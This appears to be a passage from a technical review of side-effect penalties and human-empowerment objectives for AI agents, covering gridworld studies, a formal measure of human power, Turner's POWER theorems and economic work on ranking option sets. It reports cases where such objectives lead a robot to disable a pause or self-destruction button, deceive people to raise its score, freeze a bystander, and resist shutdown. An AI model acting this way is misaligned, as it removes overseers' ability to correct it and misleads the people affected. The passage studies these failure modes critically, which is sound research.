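A variant of the formula replaces returns with a simpler measure, the share of other people who can still start a given task. In one test, an agent has to collect a package from a locked mail room and leave the key in one of three places. The agent can enter every room, so its own options are the same wherever it leaves the key. Five other people may need the key later. Two of them can enter the nearest room, four the next one, and all five a common area further away.

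With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room and shut out three people. With α₂ at 5 it served four people, and with α₂ at 25 it served all five. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, so including the last person (a fifth of the group) is worth one extra step when α₂ is 5 and five extra steps when α₂ is 25.

A small weight can sometimes produce most of the effect. The 2021 version describes a workshop that two agents use at the same time, sharing one key. The first agent learns, and the second follows a fixed routine.

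| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With almost no weight on the second agent, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so this becomes worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waits for the second to go first, which lowers its own reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8. In a version where the agents take turns, a high weight made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory for the second. This lowered the first agent's reward by more than it raised the second's, so their average reward fell.

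The weights do not determine how to combine the interests of several people. In another test, an agent plays with a doll and leaves it for five others, who enter from different places. The agent leaves the doll near the majority if it is rewarded for their average return, and where the longest walk is as short as possible if it is rewarded for the lowest return. A third rule uses the future-task method's filter, min(V(s′), V(s₀)), with the starting state s₀ as the baseline, so the agent earns nothing for making anyone better off. Under this rule, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one person worse off.

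Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that even under the last rule, the agent might cause a negative side effect and do just enough good to make up for it. If it broke a person's favourite mug but left her a hot kettle, V might not change. Empowerment has a similar fault, since it stays the same when an agent swaps the sushi for a vase.

Giving one person's interests a high weight can also harm someone else. In a third test, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The owner loses 20 points each time someone walks through. With a weight of 0 on the owner, the acting agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes round. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that forces the third agent to take the long way too, even though it gives the third agent the same weight as itself. Building the fence becomes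 worthwhile at a weight of a little over 2.5, when the benefit of keeping the third agent out exceeds the points lost by building it.

All of this depends on knowing other people's value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they offer no method for doing so and acknowledge that a wrong distribution over these functions could lead to harm. Different people's rewards also have no obvious common scale. Random goals could replace some of the missing knowledge. Designers who don't know what the next cook will want could draw goals at random and score each one by how well she could achieve it. They would still need to know her height and her allergy, but these are easier to observe than her future wishes. Empathic Q-learning, which has the agent imagine itself in her place instead of modelling her, would not work here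 because the agent would imagine itself without the allergy.

Another problem is that the agent receives the extra term only when it finishes. If other people's expected returns are negative, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other cases.

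### Counting another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward a helper for giving another agent, the leader, more choice. Their first measure of choice, discrete choice, is the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. The second, entropic choice, is the uncertainty about where the leader will end up, so states it would rarely reach count for less. The third, immediate choice, covers only the leader's next step. None of the three uses a value function.

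These measures are easier to estimate than empowerment because they leave out the link between the leader's actions and the outcome. But if a faulty panel opens one of eight doors at random, whichever button the leader presses, her entropic choice is 3 bits and her empowerment is zero. A helper that maximised entropic choice would have no reason to repair the panel.

The tests included opening doors for the leader, foraging for food and playing tag, and the helpers sometimes did as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate. But in a test with a dead end, a helper with a short horizon blocked the leader's path to its goal. On open ground, a leader can reach 25 squares within three steps, counting the one it stands on, while at the end of a narrow corridor it can reach only four. A helper that counts the squares the leader can reach within three steps therefore has a reason to keep it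 out of the corridor, even if the goal is at the end. With a longer horizon, the leader has time to walk back out, so the difference shrinks.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Most tests of such assistants involve one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, whom the assistant is not supposed to help. In their gridworlds, the assistant can move boxes, but the user and the bystander can't move boxes or walk through each other. Each person earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and both can stand on the same goal square, so both can succeed.

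In one hand-built layout, the user starts trapped in a corner. An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment pushes a box to the right and frees her, but the box then blocks a hallway and traps the bystander. The user would gain just as much if the assistant stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant could also pull the box back afterwards, but its reward gives it no reason to. The same thing happens with AvE's variance score and with discrete and entropic choice.

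Penalizing the assistant for side effects on its own options would probably not help here. AUP gives only a small penalty for changes the agent can quickly reverse, and the assistant can undo the push in a few steps. The bystander can't move boxes, so the change is permanent for them unless the assistant reverses it. When the researchers removed the assistant's ability to pull, the assistant helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

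In another layout, the assistant had no body but could move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to freeze the bystander more often as training went on. Its reward had no term for the bystander, but a frozen bystander can't step into the user's way.

### Defining the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant. Let J_B be the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

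D_B = J_B(with the reference assistant) − J_B(with the trained assistant)

is greater than zero. Their theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ, compared with some alternative. If η measures how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, and all other differences between the two give the bystander back at most ε, then

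D_B ≥ ηδ − ε.

For example, suppose the bystander loses at least half a bit each time the hallway is blocked, and the trained assistant blocks it four more times than the reference does. If everything else the assistant does restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off. Closing a bottleneck is a trade-off action of this kind if it also benefits the user. The theorem mainly adds up these losses and gains. It assumes that the assistant takes trade-off actions more often than the reference does, and experiments must test whether training produces that habit.

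The experiments also use a rough estimate of empowerment. For each possible first move, the program simulates a few steps in which everyone moves at random, then calculates how much the person's final position reveals about that first move. With a horizon of three steps, two random steps follow the first and make its effect harder to detect. On open ground with four possible moves, the estimate is about 0.62 bits, while a person who could plan all three moves would have 4 bits of empowerment. An obstacle more than three steps away has no effect on the estimate.

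The estimate also differs from effective empowerment. The simulated people use A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path to a goal, so their moves are largely predictable and their effective empowerment would be close to zero with or without the box in the hallway. The estimate avoids this problem by assuming that people move randomly.

### How often it happens

The researchers first varied the hand-built layout by moving the key and the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations, including some in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not block the way with the box. But all 110 variations shared one hallway, so they give little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

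The later version of the study therefore uses 400 generated layouts of five by five squares, with the three-step horizon. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on the set-up. The range was 49% to 96% for goal inference, in which the assistant tries to get the user to her goal.

In both cases, the harm arises because the assistant serves one person in a space that two people share. The first version of the paper presented the problem as a danger of objectives that leave out people's goals. But an assistant that works towards the user's goal has just as little reason to leave the hallway open for someone else, and it did more harm by this measure.

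Letting the assistant freeze the bystander raised the rate of disempowerment for one of the two objectives and lowered it for the other. Both results are possible because the study measures the rate against an assistant that acts at random. Freezing lets a trained assistant directly keep the bystander out of the user's path, which tends to raise the rate. But the random assistant also freezes the bystander now and then, which lowers the standard of comparison. A trained assistant that rarely freezes the bystander can therefore look better than it did without that option. An assistant that does nothing, as used in the work on side effects, would be a more natural reference and would avoid this problem.

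The percentages also depend on how the program generates layouts. It starts the user in a confined spot surrounded by boxes, puts the other boxes away from the bystander's path, and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach a goal. The user therefore has much to gain from moving boxes, and the bystander has something to lose. Such layouts are good for testing whether the harm can occur but a poor basis for estimating how often a hospital robot would block a patient's way while helping a nurse, especially since real patients can ask the robot to move.

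### Giving the bystander a share

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 110 variations of the hand-built layout, expecting it to fall short. In the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward.

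The user earned significantly less reward than she did with an assistant that served only her. In one layout that the paper examines closely, both she and the bystander still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is a fault depends on whom the assistant is meant to serve. Yang and colleagues first described it as a failure to assist effectively, but later added that an assistant that gives up some of the user's reward to preserve a bystander's agency may be better aligned with society's values.

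Adding up people's scores does not rule out disempowering a bystander. An action that gives the user two bits and takes one from the bystander still raises the total, though other ways of combining the scores would treat that action differently. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which is feasible for one simulated person with a few moves but much harder in a hospital corridor full of strangers.

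## Measuring human power over every possible goal

Empowerment can rise because a person gains control over things that no goal involves, and adding it up across people lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a different measure for an assistant to increase. The assistant estimates how likely a person would be to attain each of many possible goals if she pursued it, then combines these estimates into one number without guessing which goal she actually has. Their second version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the formula from axioms.

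### From goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states. For example, the goal "the lamp is on" is the set of all states in which the lamp is on, whatever else is true in them. In the 2026 version, every state must belong to at least one goal, so a person in any state has already attained at least one goal.

Her capability for a goal g in state s is

C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ E[C_g(s′)],

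where s′ is the next state. If the world reaches a final state outside g, the capability is 0. C is therefore the discounted probability that she attains the goal. Attainable utility assumes the best possible behaviour, but C depends on a model of what this person would do if she wanted g. If she would never find the light switch, her capability for "the lamp is on" is low even though the switch works.

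Her individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so goals she can reliably achieve count for more. The table shows her power with ζ = 2, ignoring discounting, and what it would be with ζ = 1.

| What she can attain | Sum with ζ = 2 | Power with ζ = 2 | Power with ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present state only | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The present state and two certain goals | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
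| The present state and two goals with a 50% chance each | 1.5 | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
| The present state and four goals with a 50% chance each | 2 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

The last row describes a choice between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two different goals. If ζ were 1, that choice would be worth as much as a choice between two goals that could each be reached with certainty.

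Seven axioms lead to the formula for individual power. Three require that the labels of the goals make no difference, that power rises with every capability, and that goals equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation is better. Together, they imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. A fourth axiom requires that an unattainable goal add nothing. A fifth requires that delaying every goal equally not change which of two situations is better, which forces each term to be a power of C. A preference for reliable goals then makes the exponent greater than 1.

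The last axiom concerns two unrelated games played at once, where each combined goal pairs one goal from each game. It requires the human's total power to equal the sum of her power in each game. If she can reach three goals with certainty in one game and five in the other, she can reach fifteen combined goals, so the formula needs a logarithm to turn the product into a sum.

Heitzig and Potham prove that the formula follows from these axioms, but the axioms leave some choices open. For the discounting in C, they took the simplest form that fits. They favour ζ = 2 because it makes two opposite cases symmetric. A person who can choose any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power, if the present state doesn't count. They suggest that a person who gets one of the k outcomes at random, whatever she does, should have −log₂ k bits, which holds only when ζ = 2.

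Including goals in the measure solves one problem with empowerment. When the button panel is rewired so that every button opens the wrong door, a person who doesn't adapt still has 3 bits of empowerment, but her individual power falls from 3.17 bits to 0, counting the present state and each open door as goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment can guarantee anything about what a person can achieve.

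### Combining people, times and risks

The next layer combines the power of everyone the robot affects:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower P. Two axioms, on anonymity and on adding an all-powerful person (which must change nothing), shape the formula. Another requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increase the total.

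A plain sum of each person's power, which Yang and colleagues tried, would favour an action that gives the user two bits and takes one from the bystander. With this formula, the answer depends on how much power each person already has. If both start with 2 bits and ξ is 1, the formula's total rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so the robot should not take the action. If the user starts with 1 bit and the bystander with 3, the total falls from 0.63 to 0.38, so the robot should take it.

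A corollary shows that gains by k people cannot compensate for another person's fall from 1 bit to 0 as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, so this guarantee covers gains by only one other person. With three people at 1 bit each, the robot could take one person's last bit if the other two each rose above 2 bits, which is the power of someone who can achieve any of four goals with certainty. Protecting one person against gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

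The robot then combines P over all future steps and over possible futures. The axioms for these layers allow formulas that reward, ignore or penalise uncertainty about the future and uneven power over time. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise both.

Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is long-term human power, in bits, after that action. With β_r at 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. This soft maximisation is meant to limit the damage from errors in the measure, which will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. It also means that the robot sometimes takes bad actions. According to the supplement to the 2025 paper, a robot with access to a switch that destroys the world would use it with some small probability.

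Designers could instead make long-term human power a constraint, so that a robot doing some other job is not allowed to reduce it. That would be closer to preserving options than to maximising them. The 2026 paper mentions this possibility but analyses only the maximiser.

### Which behaviour has support

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow instructions, accept correction and hesitate before irreversible changes. Their evidence for these and related claims varies.

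| Behaviour | Support | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door for a person | Simulated | One small grid and one person |
| Limiting the number of options it offers | Proved | One person who makes random errors in a single choice |
| Committing to a policy in advance | Proved | One perfectly rational person |
| Asking for confirmation | Formula proved, best number found numerically | The robot has promised to obey eventually and values only present power |
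| Allowing a pause but preventing its own destruction | Approximate formulas and numerical examples | One person who uses each button at a fixed rate |
| Avoiding irreversible change and following social norms | Mostly argued | A few worked examples |

In the 2025 paper's simulation, a locked door separates a person from the square she wants to reach, and only the robot can fetch the key and open the door. The robot doesn't know which square she wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. The program first used Q-learning to learn how she would move toward each square. The robot then learned its own policy from her estimated power, with ζ at 2, ξ at 1 and both discount factors at 0.99. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

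The test shows that the measure can guide learning in a small world. It doesn't show an advantage over simpler measures, since a plain count of the squares the person can reach would also favour opening the door. The test involved only one person, so it didn't test the formula for combining power across people. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and its planned companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests does not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

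In a 2025 example about following orders, a person wants a robot to do either task A or task B. If the robot just does A, only one goal is attainable, and her power is 0 bits (this version of the measure doesn't count the present state). If it offers two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, so each goal has a 50% chance and her power is −1 bit. If it promises to do A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, her power is 1 bit, assuming she never makes mistakes. The robot therefore has a reason to give commands a fixed meaning.

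The general proof covers less than this example suggests. It shows that, with one perfectly rational person, the robot does best by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, because she can then plan around it, but it doesn't show that this policy is obedient. It also assumes that the robot can communicate its whole policy, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge will generally be impossible.

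If a human gives the wrong command 10% of the time and her discount factor is 0.99, a robot that obeys immediately gives her a discounted chance of 0.89 of getting the right task. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice gives only 0.958 because of the delay, so the robot should ask once. The 2025 paper recommended asking twice because its formula didn't discount the first round of questions.

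This calculation doesn't depend on whether the task can be undone. A separate argument supports extra caution with irreversible tasks. Once the robot has carried one out, the human can't take the command back, so a robot that values her later power has a reason to wait. It has the same reason even if she has already made up her mind.

**Avoiding irreversible change.** In a worked example from the 2025 supplement, a robot decides whether to give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it reduces the number of goals she can attain from about 100 to one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot should give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is less than about one in a million at each step. Few people would object to that, but the measure also gives the robot a weaker reason to discourage any choice that narrows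 her later options, such as having a child. The maximiser has no baseline to prevent this interference.

**Accepting correction.** A pause button gives a person an extra option, but she loses the robot's help whenever she presses it. In the 2026 paper's numerical example, her power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the button working only if she would press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because she would then lose its help permanently.

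The paper treats these two numbers as bits, but its formulas fit only if the numbers count attainable goals, as they did in 2025. On that reading, the robot adds 0.15 bits to her power. For a robot that adds 10 bits, entering bits into the paper's objective (with ξ and the weight on evenness over time both set to 1) lowers the threshold to about one step in a thousand. A robot that believes it is more useful will therefore tolerate being paused less often.

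Heitzig and Potham respond that it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since the robot resists only when doing so increases human power by its own measure. But people most need to stop the robot when that measure, or the model behind it, is wrong. They also suggest, but have not tested, having the robot assume that it may break down or become corrupted, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it.

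### Dividing the world into goals

Although the method is meant to cover all goals, it can't count every set of states as a goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and every set of outcomes is a goal. A person who can bring about only one outcome attains every set that contains it, which is 512 sets, or 9 bits. A person who can bring about any of the ten attains 1,023 sets, or about 10 bits. Going from one attainable outcome to all ten would therefore add only about one bit. Designers have to choose which sets to count, and their choice affects the result.

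In the earlier choice between eight doors and a dimmer with 1,024 settings, the dimmer gives the person 10 bits and the doors give her 3.17, counting the present state, if each door and each setting is a separate goal. If the only goals for the lamp are "on" and "off", the dimmer gives her at most 1.58 bits, and the robot should choose the doors. A robot using this measure can therefore avoid the useless dimmer only if somebody has already decided that its settings don't matter.

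Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that this could distort the measure or allow manipulation. An appendix to the 2026 paper proposes making each single state a goal, so that designers no longer choose the goals separately. Power then has a recursive formula, which saves computation because the robot doesn't have to add up the goals one by one:

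2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′).

Here p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches the next state s′ if she is trying to. But this only moves the choice into the description of the world, where dividing the dimmer more finely again adds goals. The 2025 paper had considered single-state goals and rejected them as too specific for complex environments, partly because the set of goals would not behave well when designers refine the world model.

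Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues warn that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of goals. They leave the problem and a proposed repair to a separate manuscript. They also point out that goals such as "never enter the room" concern a whole course of events. The measure can include such goals if each state records its history, but this greatly increases the number of states.

### Treating every goal alike

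The neutrality axiom requires power to depend on how attainable the goals are, not which goals they are. If a robot makes the hospital unreachable but makes a cinema reachable with the same probability, the person's power stays the same. Gains can cancel losses, as they do with empowerment, whereas the swap would affect relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

The preference for reliability adds to the problem. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of attaining one goal and a 40% chance of attaining another. With ζ at 2, these add 0.52 to the sum. Changing the chances to 70% and 30% raises this to 0.58, so the robot has a reason to make the easier goal more likely by making the harder one less likely. That might be sensible if the goals matter equally, but the harder one could matter more to the person, for example if it is recovering from an illness.

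Heitzig and Potham answer that designers could replace the plain sum with a weighted one. The 2025 supplement includes a model with such weights, in which two people share money that buys influence over features of the world. An equal split of the money remained best whether goals about many features had lower or higher weights than goals about few. This supports one conclusion under a few choices of weights, but it doesn't address the hospital example.

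The 2026 paper also suggests letting the robot update the weights as it learns what people want. Designers could then choose a point between a robot that only preserves people's power and one that pursues their apparent goals. The hospital would get more weight if people often want to go there, but the robot would again depend on estimates of people's actual goals, which the method was meant to avoid.

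### Predicting what people would do

To calculate C, the robot needs to know how a person would behave under each possible goal, including goals she has never had. It can't learn this directly by observing her. Heitzig and Potham propose modeling her behavior as a mixture of habits, which include social norms, and deliberate choices that are Boltzmann-rational with reliability β.

The choice of β can matter a great deal. If the robot can offer any number of options, each leading to a different goal, the number that maximises her power is about

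(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

The 2025 supplement suggests values of β between about 3 and 7, based on error rates between 5% and 0.1%. With ζ at 2, the best menu has 19 options when β is 3 and about 1,100 when β is 7. If the robot assumes β is 7 but it is actually 3, the human faces about 1,100 options and picks the one she wants less than 2% of the time.

Even with the correct β, the measure only weakly guards against overwhelming people with options. A person choosing from the 19-option menu gets what she wants only 53% of the time. With three options she would succeed 91% of the time, but the measure scores the longer menu higher. For any fairly high β, her success rate on the highest-scoring menu is close to 1 − 1/ζ, or about half when ζ is 2.

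In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham state that they include this assumption "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make commitments. The 2026 version drops the assumption from its general framework, but its proof about commitments still needs assumptions about what people believe the robot might do.

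The robot can also have reason to manipulate people's beliefs. In another 2025 example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both correctly predict the other's choice, one cooperates and the other doesn't, and their chances of success are 33% and 100%. If the robot deceives each into believing that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate and each succeeds 75% of the time. The deception scores higher on the measure because it raises the weaker person's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for differences between people's beliefs and the robot's own predictions, which would give the robot a reason to share those predictions. They also call for independent testing of the whole approach, partly because training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour and lead the robot into "wishful thinking".

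## What random goals count and what they leave out

Designers who give every goal the same weight still have to decide how much losing one option matters, and the answer depends on the measure they use. Suppose a model has N states, and a person can move to any of k of them and stay there. If each state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best reward within her reach averages k/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues use the first two cases, 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two. If the goal is a single state chosen at random, she can reach it with probability k/N. Her empowerment is log₂ k bits.

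| | Random rewards | Random goal state | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k states in reach | k/(k + 1) | k/N | log₂ k |
| Loss of one state out of 2 | 1/6 | 1/N | 1 bit |
| Loss of one state out of 100 | 0.0001 | 1/N | 0.0145 bits |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that only the lost state will meet people's needs. Their expected loss is 30% of the state's value, whether they had one alternative or 99. With random rewards, however, the loss counts about 1,700 times as much when there was one alternative as when there were 99, and with empowerment about 70 times as much. A penalty weight for random rewards that is just large enough to protect one option out of two would therefore have to be about 1,700 times as large to protect one out of 100.

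The number is so small because random rewards make most things easy to replace. If an agent can reach 100 states and loses one, that state was the best one for only one random goal in a hundred, and the second-best state for that goal is on average 0.01 worse. Destroying 50 of the 100 states lowers the average attainable reward by only 0.01. About half of the random goals lose their best state, but nearly all of them have a substitute that is almost as good. Assuming that such a substitute exists is reasonable for a coffee mug but not for insulin.

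How well one state can substitute for another depends on the distribution of random rewards. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution, in which a few states are worth far more than the rest, the best of k states has an average reward of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Losing one state lowers this average by 1/k, which is 0.5 with 2 states and 0.01 with 100. The sum grows almost logarithmically with k, so empowerment behaves much like an average over random goals of this kind. The random goal state is the extreme case, where one state has all the reward and no other state can replace it.

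In the room with ten vases, uniform rewards give a loss of 0.001 for breaking the first vase and 0.17 for breaking the last, which almost reverses the pattern of relative reachability. Empowerment gives the same loss for every vase, which is the right pattern if people have a separate and equally important use for each one.

The measures all give a higher score to more states than to fewer, but they can rank risky options differently. Under uniform rewards, five states for certain scores higher than a coin toss between 100 states and one (0.83 against 0.75 on average). The coin toss scores higher under empowerment, with an average of 3.3 bits against 2.3, and under counting.

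### What counts as one state

All these numbers also depend on how designers divide the world into states. The table gives the loss from breaking the same vase under three descriptions of the world.

| Description | States in reach, before and after | Random rewards | Random goal state | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole or broken | 2, 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Whole, or one of ten arrangements of the shards | 11, 10 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.14 bits |
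| Whole in one of ten places, or broken | 11, 1 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 3.46 bits |

With random rewards, the loss is 55 times as large under the last description as under the second. A prior that treats all states alike puts half the weight on the shards in the first row and ten elevenths in the second, so a prior that is uniform under one description is uneven under another. No prior is neutral between descriptions, so designers who don't choose weights explicitly still set them when they decide what counts as a state.

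Taking the description from data doesn't avoid this. Ollivier defines his priors over goals, which he calls uninformative, using the states that appear in a set of recordings. A state that makes up 1% of the recordings has a 1% chance of becoming the target, and gives a reward of 100 if it does. Under his white-noise prior, rewards also vary more in states that rarely appear. These choices keep the mathematics well defined when states are continuous, but two teams with different recordings of the same kitchen would get different priors over goals.

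Armstrong and Levinstein, like Krakovna, recommended a coarse description of the world. Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this. Small disturbances can grow until they show up even in a coarse description, as when an agent's movements change next month's weather. A more advanced system may also develop its own description in order to predict better, and its designers would no longer control how detailed it is. Better prediction can even make a penalty less useful, because an agent that foresees every distant consequence of moving has a reason not to move at all. The size of the change in the state also doesn't distinguish a harmless effect, such as a different pattern of clouds, from a harmful one, such as a hurricane.

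Lindner and colleagues favour another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, averaged over all other disturbances. The agent then receives no penalty for an action that leaves the chance of rain unchanged, even though the action will change the actual weather. They knew of no working version in 2021.

### The same average as a measure of power

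Turner and colleagues define an agent's POWER, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, as its average ability across a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_R(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step. In the two-state vase example, where the average optimal values were 6.5 and 5, POWER is (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3 with the vase whole and (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 with it broken. The difference is 1/6, as in the first table. POWER also depends on how much of the time the agent can use an option. If the agent could visit the second state only on every other step, POWER would be 0.59 instead of 0.67.

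Because POWER depends on the prior, Turner and colleagues ask what holds for most priors. They take any prior and reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose that everything an agent can do from state B has a counterpart among the things it can do from state A. For each resulting prior that gives B more POWER, swapping the rewards of the counterparts produces one that gives A more. A therefore has more POWER at least as often as B does. For example, let the vase be whole in A and broken in B. If a goal assigns a reward of 0.9 to shards and 0.2 to a whole vase, both states have a POWER of 0.9, because the agent in A can still smash the vase. If the rewards are swapped, A has a POWER of 0.9 and B has 0.2.

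*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens a related result. In a small example, an agent can settle in any of four places, one of which is a dead end. For every reward function, avoiding the dead end is best in at least three quarters of the reshuffled versions, roughly because a random assignment puts the highest reward there only one time in four. The paper suggests that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps one reward function in a million.

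These theorems make the case for protecting random goals depend somewhat less on the choice of prior. But they give every reshuffling of rewards equal weight, and Turner and colleagues note that some are likelier than others, since designers try to specify good rewards. People's future goals will be one particular assignment of rewards to states, and the theorems don't identify which one. They also show which state has more POWER but not by how much, and calculating a penalty requires the size of the difference.

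The same formula can describe the danger that an agent will resist being switched off. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 99 states or be switched off for good. Its POWER under uniform rewards is 0.99 while it is on and 0.5 once it is off. A patient agent with a random goal would accept being switched off only one time in a hundred. If designers reward the agent for high POWER, it gains 0.49 by disabling the switch. If they instead penalise changes in POWER from a default in which they switch it off, it loses reward for the same 0.49 when it disables the switch.

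That is why Turner could use one idea in both halves of his thesis, first to restrain agents and then to explain why they might resist shutdown. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already suggested that designers might prefer an agent to avoid positions where it *could* easily cause side effects, even convenient ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with long horizons will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They add that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's gain in POWER reduces another's.

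### How economists rank sets of options

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. They never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and they may like two menus combined better than either alone. A person who knew what she would pick would have no reason to want the combination, because her favourite item would already be on one of the two menus. Kreps showed that such choices can be explained as those of someone who is uncertain about her future tastes. In the notation of the economist Philipp Sadowski, the value of a menu A is

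V(A) = Σ_s μ(s) · max u_s(x),

where the maximum is over the items x in A. Here s is a possible taste, μ(s) is its probability, and u_s(x) is how much someone with that taste likes x. If the tastes are goals and the menu is the set of states within reach, this is average attainable utility. Kreps worked back from people's choices to their possible tastes, whereas designers who use random goals make up the tastes and derive the choices.

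Designers can't recover the prior just by watching which options people keep, because choices among menus don't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is (Sadowski, *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, 2009). A 20% chance of a use worth 10 and a 40% chance of a use worth 5 both make a vase worth 2. The difference matters little for a side-effect penalty, which depends only on the product of probability and value, but it matters when people get new information. If they learn that they will certainly want the vase, its value rises to 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. Sadowski's solution is to observe how choices change with information.

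A separate line of work tried to rank menus by the freedom they offer, without using tastes. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three plausible axioms. All menus with one item offer equal freedom, two items offer more than one, and adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more. By the first axiom, {train} and {blue car} are equal, so by the third, {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} are equal too. Repeating this step makes all menus of the same size equal, so the only possible ranking is by the number of items. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive. A traveller choosing between a red car and a blue car has less real choice than one choosing between a red car and a train, but the ranking treats them as equal.

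The economist Amartya Sen argues that the quality of the options matters as well as their number. He uses "capabilities" to mean people's real freedom to live in ways they value and have reason to value. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, connects this dispute to priors over goals. Kenneth Arrow proposed valuing a menu by averaging over possible preferences, as in Kreps's formula. Foster notes that if every ordering of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting. The calculation resembles the one for random rewards. If utility is an option's rank among N options, the best option in a menu of k has an average rank of (N + 1) · k/(k + 1), so the menu's value depends only on its size.

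Sen's objection therefore applies to an uninformative prior, not to the formula, which can give good options more weight if designers know which ones are good. Adding that knowledge after menus have been ranked by freedom is harder. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of combining a freedom ranking with people's preferences. The combined ranking can be inconsistent unless the preferences already favour menus with more freedom.

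Foster also describes a way to rank menus without probabilities, in which one menu ranks above another only if every possible preference agrees. When any preference is possible, this rule can only compare a menu with its own subsets. An agent using it would recognise that closing a hospital is a loss, but could not tell whether replacing the hospital with a cinema is one.

### Harms that leave the options open

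Suppose a robot traps someone's hand in a door, and the pain lasts an hour but afterwards she can do everything she could do before. If rewards are random, being in pain earns as much on average as being comfortable, so the hour itself counts as almost no loss. The same is true if a robot reads a person's diary and puts it back. Designers could account for the injury with a prior that gives pain a low reward, but that would be ordinary reward design, because they would be specifying something they already know people dislike.

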